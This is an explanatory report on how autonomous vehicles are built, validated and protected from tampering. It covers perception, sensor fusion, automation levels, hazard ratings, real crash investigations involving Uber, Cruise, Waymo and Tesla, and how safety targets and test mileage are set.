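# Validating Autonomous Vehicles and Protecting Them from Tampering: Perception, Decision-Making and Safety Evidence

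## The driving system, its parts and the kinds of risk

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving while engaged. Vehicles with an ADS, called autonomous vehicles, already carry paying passengers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go runs a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Because no human checks each decision as the car makes it, the maker has to show in advance that the system drives safely, which is called validation. The maker also has to show that the system stays safe under tampering, which is deliberate manipulation of the car's surroundings, sensors, software or data. Both tasks start with understanding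 the system's parts and what passes between them.

### What each part passes on

Take a car driving at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, down a street with an empty parking strip two metres wide along the kerb. Thirty metres ahead a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. If nothing reacts, the car reaches her after 2.7 seconds. By then she has walked 3.8 metres, which puts her in the middle of the lane. (The figures here and below are invented for illustration.)

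*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual chain of parts, and data about the pedestrian passes through all of them. The sensors deliver raw measurements, such as images, laser points and radar echoes, in which nothing has yet been identified as a pedestrian. Perception, the part that turns sensor data into a description of objects, road and signals, produces a list with one entry per object. Each entry has a box for position and size, a label, a confidence score and, after a few frames of tracking, a velocity. Her entry might be "pedestrian, confidence 0.91, 30 metres ahead, 3.7 metres to the right, moving left at 1.4 metres per second".

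Localisation works out the car's position, often to within centimetres, and its heading by matching sensor data against a stored map. The other parts use these to determine which lane the car is in and whether there is a crossing nearby. Prediction uses the object list and the map to forecast where other road users will be over the next several seconds, for example an 80% chance that a pedestrian keeps walking and a 20% chance that she stops at the edge of the lane. The planner then chooses a path and speed, in this case staying in lane and braking at 6 metres per second squared, and outputs a trajectory, which is a series of positions with a time and speed for each. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

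At that braking rate the car needs 10.3 metres to stop. It travels another 5.6 metres in the half second the whole chain takes to run, which leaves about 14 of the 30 metres. At the car's speed, that is a margin of roughly 1.3 seconds, which all the parts share.

Authors differ on where one part ends and the next begins. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) place localisation and prediction inside planning, so what they call a planning failure may be called a prediction failure in another paper. They also point out that each part treats the previous part's output as correct.

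Even a perfect object list can omit information the planner needs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which perception detects much the same free road ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the other is a street with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left, just after lessons have ended. On the motorway, the car can use the free space. On the street, children may come out from between parked cars, and the permitted speed may be too fast. It also matters whether it is a school day or a holiday, which object detectors do not measure.

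### What the sensors measure and miss

| Sensor | Measures | Misses or does badly | The pedestrian at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light and colour, in a dense flat image | Distance, which software must infer; low light | Outline and posture |
| Lidar | Distance, by timing infrared laser pulses | Colour; fine detail at long range | A thin cluster of points at a precise distance |
| Radar | Distance, direction and closing speed, even in fog and rain | Fine shape; sideways movement | A blurred echo with almost no speed of its own |
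| Satellite positioning | The car's own place on Earth | Everything around the car; weak between tall buildings | Nothing |

A lidar whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart places points about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so perhaps five fall across the pedestrian's body. At 100 metres the points are 35 centimetres apart and only one or two hit her. Radar measures speed only along the line between itself and the object, and she is walking almost at right angles to that line. Her movement changes the closing speed by less than 0.2 metres per second, so on speed alone she is hard to tell from a lamp post.

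Satellite positioning helps only with localisation. An inertial measurement unit, which tracks the car's acceleration and orientation, lets the car keep estimating its position when the satellite signal drops out.

Sensor fusion combines these sources into one estimate of the scene, and Khan and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing it. In early fusion, software combines raw or nearly raw data before detecting objects. For example, it projects each lidar point onto the camera image, using a calibration matrix that records how the two sensors sit relative to each other, and one model learns from both. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the boxes they produce. It projects the lidar's box into the image and accepts a match if the two boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total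 area they cover.

Suppose the camera's box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the lidar's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels out of the 5,000 they cover together, a ratio of 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the offset is 20 pixels instead, the ratio falls to 2,000 out of 6,000, or 0.33. The match fails, and the system records two doubtful objects where there is one person. On a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, 20 pixels is about 0.6 degrees, so a knocked sensor bracket could cause this error. Early fusion needs the same precise calibration, but errors there are harder to spot because the lidar points land on the wrong part of the image without any match failing. The rule for combining the sensors' data can therefore fail by accident or be targeted by an attacker.

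Companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxi uses only cameras. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla, which explains the appeal of using only cameras. But without other sensors, neither a tester nor the car itself has a second kind of measurement to check the cameras against.

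### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain above is a modular design, in which engineers specify what passes between the parts. In an end-to-end design, a single learned model turns sensor data into a path or directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers train the whole model at once, using errors in the final driving to adjust every layer. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. The model first learns to copy human drivers. Engineers then train it on rare cases from the fleet and from simulation, using reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins.

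In a modular car, a tester can compare the object list with a hand-labelled recording to count the missing pedestrians, and can give the planner a perfect list to see whether it brakes. A pure end-to-end model has no such list to inspect or replace. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian, a tester cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the model missed her, treated her as someone waiting at the kerb, or learned to brake late from human drivers.

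Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces also let a maker assure one module and later replace it without assuring the entire system again, provided the replacement meets the module's specification. An end-to-end model has no such interfaces, so retraining it on roadworks may change how it behaves at pedestrian crossings. In principle, every earlier test would then have to be repeated.

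Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage of modular designs has limits. The pedestrian's actions depend partly on the car's, since she may keep walking if it slows and step back if it doesn't. Prediction and planning therefore depend on each other. Once engineers let them exchange information in both directions, the car can behave badly even when every value passed between them is permissible. Fixed interfaces also discard information. For example, an entry labelled "pedestrian" may omit that she is looking at her phone.

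Researchers disagree about how far the industry has moved toward end-to-end learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who focus largely on supervised consumer systems, think it is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. They treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the first to replace the entire chain with one network. Ullrich and colleagues, writing two months earlier, found that modular systems still predominate on the road. They class the systems of Tesla and the British company Wayve as an intermediate type, trained end to end but with recognisable parts.

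A design's label matters less to a tester than whether it produces internal results to check. Some intermediate designs output a readable object list or map. But Ullrich and colleagues describe some in which this output is a side branch, and the system drives using an internal representation that people can't read. In those designs, a correct object list or map is weak evidence about the path the system chooses.

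Liu and colleagues accept that the driving system is a black box and want independent testers to judge the whole vehicle by how it drives, without knowing how it works inside. They add that such models can fail in routine driving as well as in rare situations, so a test programme that covers only rare cases would probably miss some failures.

### Levels, operating conditions and the stopped state

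How much a human still has to do depends on the automation level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the standard scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human drives, though the vehicle may give warnings or intervene momentarily in an emergency. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to intervene immediately. Only systems at Level 3 and above count as an ADS, because they perform the complete driving task while engaged. At Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over when it operates within stated conditions, and a Level 5 system is not limited to such conditions.

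EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains that a level applies to a feature in a defined setting, not to the whole car. The same car can offer Level 2 in town and Level 3 in motorway queues. Products sold as "L2++" or "supervised" self-driving may steer, brake and choose lanes for an entire trip, but they remain driver assistance because the human is responsible throughout. A crash-free trip in such a car is therefore evidence about the system and the human supervising it together.

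The stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the maker means the system to drive. One example is automated valet parking under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The car may go no faster than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set the actual limit to suit the car park. In normal operation the feature may start and stop only in parking spaces or designated handover areas. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left the car park, the trip may continue once the system confirms that the car is still inside. Because the car has to measure where it is relative to the border of its ODD, localisation errors can make it misjudge whether it has crossed that border.

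An ODD can also shrink during a trip if a part fails. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends a minimum equipment list, which names the subsystems that must be fault-free for each way of operating. A manufacturer might then allow a car with a failed radar to keep driving at lower speed in dry weather, but not in fog.

When the car can't continue safely, it must reach a mitigated risk condition, a stable stopped state that older texts call the "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, lists typical reasons: mechanical breakdown, failure of the ADS, leaving the ODD, or a human who does not respond to a request to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the United Nations rules, under which the car should be fully stopped with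 the parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

Some of those places are much safer than others. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk, but a car standing at night in a live motorway lane is an obvious counterexample. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes the stopped condition from a "safe state" because a stopped car's risk may still be unacceptably high. A tester should therefore score where and how the car stopped, as well as whether it did.

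### Three kinds of danger, and one missed stop sign

Engineers sort dangers by cause, and each cause has its own standard. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor, a value corrupted by a memory chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, covers tampering with the vehicle's electronics and software.

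Suppose the car drives through a stop sign at 40 km/h, and the object list saved from that moment has no stop sign in it. The link from the front camera may have stalled, so that perception went on processing an image from two seconds earlier, when the sign was too far away to make out. That is a malfunction, and a check on image timestamps would have caught it. Alternatively, every part may have worked, but a branch covered half the sign, the detector gave it a confidence of 0.35, and the system discards anything under 0.5. More training data with half-hidden signs, or a map that lists the sign, might fix that. Or someone may have put stickers on the sign in a pattern that makes the detector label it a speed limit.

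The film and the object list look the same in each case. The raw camera frames, with their timestamps, would usually distinguish the explanations if the car kept them, but a vandal's sticker and an attacker's sticker can produce the same pixels. Intent still matters because it changes how the risk should be estimated. A tester can estimate from ordinary driving how often branches cover signs. An attacker picks the busiest junction and repeats the attack until somebody stops it, so an average over ordinary miles is a poor measure of the danger.

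It is also unclear which standard covers the sticker. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the vehicle's electronic systems, which a sticker on a sign doesn't alter. ISO 21448 mainly covers conditions that arise without malicious intent. Unless the maker explicitly assigns the case to one team, the teams working on each standard can reasonably leave it to each other.

Liu and colleagues think ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 also don't cover a car that has no fault, perceives everything correctly and still behaves badly in traffic, for instance by braking so hard for a car cutting in that the vehicle behind hits it. That seems a narrow reading of ISO 21448, since how hard to brake is also part of the intended function. Their objection to the standards' method is stronger, because both assess the vehicle and its functions without estimating how often the car will crash among other road users.

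Validation goes roughly in this order. Engineers trace how an error in one part could lead to a crash. They then set a safety target, since without one no test result counts as a pass, and work out how many miles it would take to prove the vehicle meets it. They test perception, then prediction and planning, separately where the design allows. Then they test the whole vehicle, first in defined scenarios and then in simulations that estimate crash rates. Tampering comes after ordinary performance because testers need a baseline. If a detector misses 3 in 100 clean stop signs, missing 4 in 100 stickered ones is very little evidence that the stickers had an effect. Analysts list the threats to software, networks and data, testers manipulate the sensor input, and engineers build ways to detect manipulation and respond safely. The maker then uses these results to argue, in a safety case, that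 the system is free of unreasonable risk in its ODD, and after release checks the fleet's record against that argument.

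## How an error in one component becomes a crash

A wrong entry in the object list can cause harm only when the car acts on it. Engineers therefore begin hazard analysis by listing the car's actions that could injure someone, then trace each one back to the component errors and road conditions that could produce it.

### Listing, tracing and rating hazards

System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, helps analysts avoid gaps in the list. For every command the ADS can give, they ask what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, ends too soon or lasts too long. For braking, the car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind, brake half a second late, or release the brake while the pedestrian is still in front of it. Analysts ask the same questions about steering, accelerating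 and moving off from a stop to fill in the rest of the list.

Take the first of these, and the pedestrian who stepped off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Errors in any of five places could leave the car not braking for her:

| Where the error starts | What goes wrong | What could bring it out | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera image washes out | Low sun | Fusion, if lidar still returns points from her |
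| Perception | Her label is "other, stationary" | She is pushing a bicycle | Prediction, if it uses her past positions |
| Localisation | The estimate puts the car one lane too far left | Tall buildings, an outdated map | A comparison with the kerb that lidar measures |
| Prediction | The forecast has her stopping at the edge of the lane | A short pause in her walk | A planner that also prepares for the less likely forecast |
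| Planner | The car slows but doesn't stop | Doubt about what the object is | A separate emergency-braking check |

The last column is useful only if the later check fails for different reasons from the earlier one. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and a second check independently misses 1 in 100, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 times. If low sun causes both misses, the figure is closer to 1 in 100, and the second check adds almost nothing.

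ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, rates each hazard in a given driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and measures how often a car is in that situation, with 4 meaning more than a tenth of its operating time and 2 meaning less than a hundredth. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. The standard's table converts the ratings into a level from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

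Failing to brake for the pedestrian at 40 km/h rates 3 for severity. It rates 4 for exposure, because cars in town often meet crossing pedestrians, and 3 for controllability, because nobody in the car is driving and the pedestrian has little time to get out of the way. The total is 10, so level D applies, and the target rate for random hardware faults that could cause this failure is below one per 100 million hours of operation. Braking hard without cause in town, with another car close behind, might rate 1 for severity, 4 for exposure and 2 for controllability, a total of 7, which makes it level A.

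The scales don't suit an ADS well. Their designers assumed a human driver. Without one, only other road users can still avert the crash, so many hazards get a 3 for controllability and the scale no longer distinguishes between them. Exposure is also rated by the time each car spends in a situation, not the whole fleet. A situation that takes up a thousandth of driving time gets a 2, which lowers the level. But Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each drives ten hours a day, the fleet spends about 45 hours a day in that situation, and because the cars run much the same software, they are likely to make the same mistake.

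Most of the software in the crashes below probably ran as its engineers had written it, so analysts have to trace design gaps as well as the malfunctions that ISO 26262 rates. They also have to trace deliberate manipulation, which can enter at any row of the table above.

### Losing an object's history

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car, a Volvo XC90, was controlled by Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS), with an operator at the wheel to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

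The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was doing about 43 mph (69 km/h), so it was still more than 100 metres away and needed roughly 26 metres to stop under hard braking. Over the next few seconds her label switched repeatedly, mostly between "vehicle" and "other" and later to "bicycle". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and used a default for the new label instead. It treated an "other" as stationary and often assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its own lane. With these defaults, the software did not predict that she would cross the road in front of the car.

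The pedestrian covered nearly eight metres between detection and impact, assuming an ordinary walking pace. A straight line through her recorded positions would have shown, seconds before impact, that she was heading into the car's lane. The changing labels would have done far less damage if the system had kept her position history each time it reclassified her.

Although hitting a pedestrian is an obvious hazard, Uber's engineers also had not planned for one to cross where she did, away from a marked crossing. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

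At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a bicycle was moving into the car's path and that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second at this point, to avoid braking sharply for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. The system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, as Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* points out. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system detected the danger would have cut that to roughly 25 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

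So the planner's one remaining check relied on the operator to respond, and according to Tempe police, the operator was watching a television programme. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Something similar seems to have happened to a Waymo robotaxi on 8 May 2026, but with a police officer's instruction rather than a track. AutoSpies, summarising Waymo's recall filing, reports that the robotaxi stopped at an intersection when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

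Perception may have made no error in this case, since the officer really was out of view. A tracker might delete any object it hasn't detected for one second. A six-metre van passing at 5 metres per second hides the officer for at least 1.2 seconds, so such a tracker would delete the officer's track before the van had passed. If the planner stores the order to stop as a property of that track, the order is deleted too. AutoSpies infers that the car lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. But the car would have behaved the same way if the software had kept the order and overridden it because the intersection looked clear. A tester could tell these explanations apart by giving the planner an unbroken track of the officer and checking whether the car still moves.

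A crash report that Waymo submitted in May probably describes the same collision. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it from the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo wrote that the car stopped, proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", and slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed into the intersection. The collision happened at 8 mph in Austin and injured nobody, but both cars were towed. Waymo doesn't mention a blocked view in the narrative, so anyone tracing the cause from it alone would probably blame the planner for misjudging a gap. The form also places the car within its ODD, so Waymo had accepted intersections like this one and its hazard analysis needed to cover them.

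According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. That was almost six months after the collision. An earlier Waymo recall also began with a problem upstream of the planner. A change to prediction led cars to start moving beside stopped school buses, according to a filing with NHTSA.

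### Responses that made things worse

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors it identified: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had struck her, and had the car's own position wrong. The impact error contributed heavily to the harm because the type of impact determined what the car did next. The software recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane. That was a reasonable response to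 a side impact, but the car had hit a person with its front and should have stayed where it was.

The position history could also have revealed this error. If a tracked person is a metre or two in front of the bumper and the track ends at the moment of an impact, the most likely place for that person is under the car. A rule that kept the car still until a remote worker had looked at the camera images would have blocked a lane for only a minute or two. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from Exponent's report and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, concludes that a standard "minimal risk condition" strategy is weak in complicated situations. That seems right, because pulling over lowers risk only if the system's picture of its surroundings is accurate, and a collision is strong evidence that it may not be.

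California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, ending its driverless service. The state said it did so partly because Cruise had not told officials about the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

In the Waymo flood case, the car detected the possible hazard but drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes an unoccupied car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it away in San Antonio, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

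Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain hazards because a slower car stops sooner and hits less hard, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still float. Slowing before deep water helps only by giving the system more time to find out how deep it is. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 7 metres from 20 mph. At 20 mph, the car therefore has to start braking to a stop if the system still can't tell whether the road is passable when the water is 7 metres away. Waymo's car had no effective rule requiring it to stop in this situation on faster roads.

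The only remaining safeguard was the ODD, which could have kept the car off that road in that weather. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restriction does not correct the planner, so it protects the cars only as well as Waymo can forecast where water will collect. Waymo used the same kind of remedy in November, when it took its cars off freeways after they had entered closed lanes.

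### People as the last check

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance, so the driver is supposed to catch what the software misses. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a system meant to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the images and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether that warning works. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA counts nine crashes, one fatal.

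In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers included more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the check on it depend on the same cameras, which are the shared cause in the calculation above. Airborne dust, for example, can hide the car ahead and leave a smooth, pale image that looks a lot like empty road.

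A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July, asks for the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the alert and to disengagement. To see why those intervals matter, take a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a stationary vehicle hidden in dust 120 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 64 metres, which leaves 56 metres, or just under 1.9 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake, the system has less than 0.4 seconds to notice the dust and sound the alert. (These figures are invented, but generous to the driver.)

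A hazard analysis of driver assistance can rate a hazard as more controllable because a driver is there to intervene. That rating is justified only if the driver knows they need to intervene, and drivers in the nine crashes may not have known, according to NHTSA's letter.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but NHTSA could not yet establish which cars had it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version fails in the same way. It also suspects that the count of crashes is too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. In July NHTSA was still collecting evidence, including all material on an internal Tesla document titled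 "Radar Saves Us", so it had not yet concluded that there was a defect.

A person can also introduce the error. Tesla's robotaxis can hand control to a teleoperator, who steers and accelerates the car from elsewhere, and Electrek (2026) counts three crashes under such control. In July 2025 the ADS in an Austin robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. According to Tesla's narrative, published by Electrek, the teleoperator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another teleoperator drove a stopped car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers. For the third crash, in Houston, Tesla listed the driver as remote, which it had not done in any of its other 21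 incident reports.

The ADS in the two Austin cars had already stopped, which was inconvenient but fairly safe. The danger began when teleoperators took over. A teleoperator sees the road through cameras and a data link, and with a delay of 0.3 seconds at 9 mph, the barricade is 1.2 metres closer than it appears on the screen. The obvious safeguard is the car's own collision check, provided it stays active while a person drives remotely. At 8 mph, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 2.4 metres, so even a crude check should prevent this kind of crash. The safety monitors were another safeguard, but they either did not intervene or did so too late.

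The records don't clearly show whether the software or a teleoperator was driving in these crashes. The January report, as Platform Aeronaut reproduces it, lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged", although the narrative describes a teleoperator in control. Counting crashes by that field alone would attribute this one to the software, while excluding all remote driving would omit a hazard that the service creates.

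### Tests for the missed catches

Testers can use fault injection to look for such chains before anybody is hurt. They deliberately feed a component a wrong or missing input and watch whether any later part responds. Most of the tests below work this way. These tests cost much less than road mileage, but someone has to think of each situation first.

| Case | First error | Missed catch | Test that would have exposed it |
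|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Perception kept changing the pedestrian's label, which discarded her position history | The planner held back hard braking for a second; the operator was not watching | Replay a person pushing a bicycle across mid-block, change the label every half second, and check the predicted path and braking |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Collision software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | No check linked the vanished pedestrian to the impact before the car pulled over | Hit a dummy that ends up under the car, and pass only if the car stays still |
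| Waymo and the police officer, May 2026 | The order to stop apparently lapsed when traffic hid the officer | The planner treated a clear-looking intersection as permission to go | Have an officer stop the car, hide the officer for 1, 5 and 20 seconds, and pass only if the car waits |
| Waymo and the flood, April 2026 | The planner slowed for water that might be impassable, but did not stop | The ODD limits did not keep the car off the road | Give the planner flooded lanes at several speeds and confidence levels, and check that it stops while depth is unknown |
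| Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust | Cameras lost the vehicle ahead, or never showed it | The degradation warning came late or not at all, so the driver had little time | Drive towards a soft target in artificial dust and glare, and time the alert against the last moment a driver could brake |
| Tesla robotaxis under remote control, 2025–26 | The teleoperator steered into a fixed object | Neither an on-board collision check nor the safety monitor stopped the car | Send remote commands towards a foam barrier, with added delay on the link, and check that the car brakes itself |

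## Setting the safety target and counting the miles needed to prove it

Passing every test in that table would show that a car no longer makes six known mistakes. Whether it is safe enough to release also depends on how many crashes of any kind people will accept. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers have proposed four limits.

### Four targets

The most common target is that the car should crash less often than the average human driver, which the industry calls a positive risk balance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the German government report proposing this target also set other conditions, such as never choosing victims by personal characteristics, but that the industry usually singles out this one. The target is appealing because crash statistics provide the benchmark and any car that meets it reduces harm overall. Some people would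 release cars even before anyone can prove they meet it. Lorenzo Strigini's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) mentions a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that favoured rapid adoption because it would make roads safer sooner. He adds that this raises ethical questions about transferring risk between future and current road users.

The main objection is that the human average is too easy to beat. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%. An autonomous car, which can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, could therefore drive worse than a typical sober, attentive person and still beat the average.

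The second target is to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The British government proposes this standard in *Automated vehicles*, its June 2026 consultation, because the average for human drivers includes people who are impaired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. Industry respondents have since objected that nobody has defined a higher standard.

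The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to measure because, as Waymo explains on its safety data page, people move in and out of an attentive state and nobody knows how many miles they drive in it. The British government sets no numerical target, partly because it lacks data, and plans instead to judge behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. That inference is less reliable for software than for people. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume the person recognises a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, but Uber's software did not recognise one.

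The standard is easier to apply in single scenarios. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and scores whether the system does better or worse.

The third target, no unreasonable risk, comes from ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a given context by society's moral concepts. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its strength is that a car can fail for one bad behaviour even if its overall record is good. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for patterns of crashes that share a cause, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's net safety.

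The definition's weakness is that it contains no number. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release, including predicted crash rates, cybersecurity and improper stops, but they publish no thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how close a release came to failing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study that included test engineers at several companies, found no generally effective way of deciding when a system is safe enough.

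The fourth target is that no group of road users should end up worse off. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that society might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died. The British draft principles are looser, ruling out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. Ruling out any increase could block a car that saves many lives overall because it would cause a few more deaths in one group.

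A car can easily meet one of these targets and fail another. The invented figures below are deaths per billion miles.

| | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 10 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Car A causes half as many deaths as the average driver, but slightly more than careful drivers do, and it doubles deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Car B causes slightly fewer deaths than the average driver and doesn't increase deaths among people inside or outside vehicles, but it kills more than twice as many people as careful drivers do. Car A is the better choice by total deaths, though a cyclist might reasonably prefer Car B. The table doesn't provide enough information to determine whether either car poses an unreasonable risk. For example, if three of Car A's four victims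 outside vehicles were crossing unlit roads at night, NHTSA could treat that as a defect regardless of the total.

Favarò and colleagues argue that a maker needs both overall crash rates and standards for single events. That seems right, since Car A's problem doesn't show up in its total. But each added target needs its own evidence, and measuring crash rates takes a great many miles.

### The mileage rule

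Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of r per mile and each mile is independent. It completes one mile without a crash with probability 1 − r, and n miles with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−rn) when r is small. If r is the highest rate the target allows, a car with that rate or a worse one has at most an exp(−rn) chance of driving n miles without a crash. Setting exp(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or 2.996, so the manufacturer needs about 3/r crash-free miles to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r.

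The 95% means that a car too dangerous to meet the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to meet the target.

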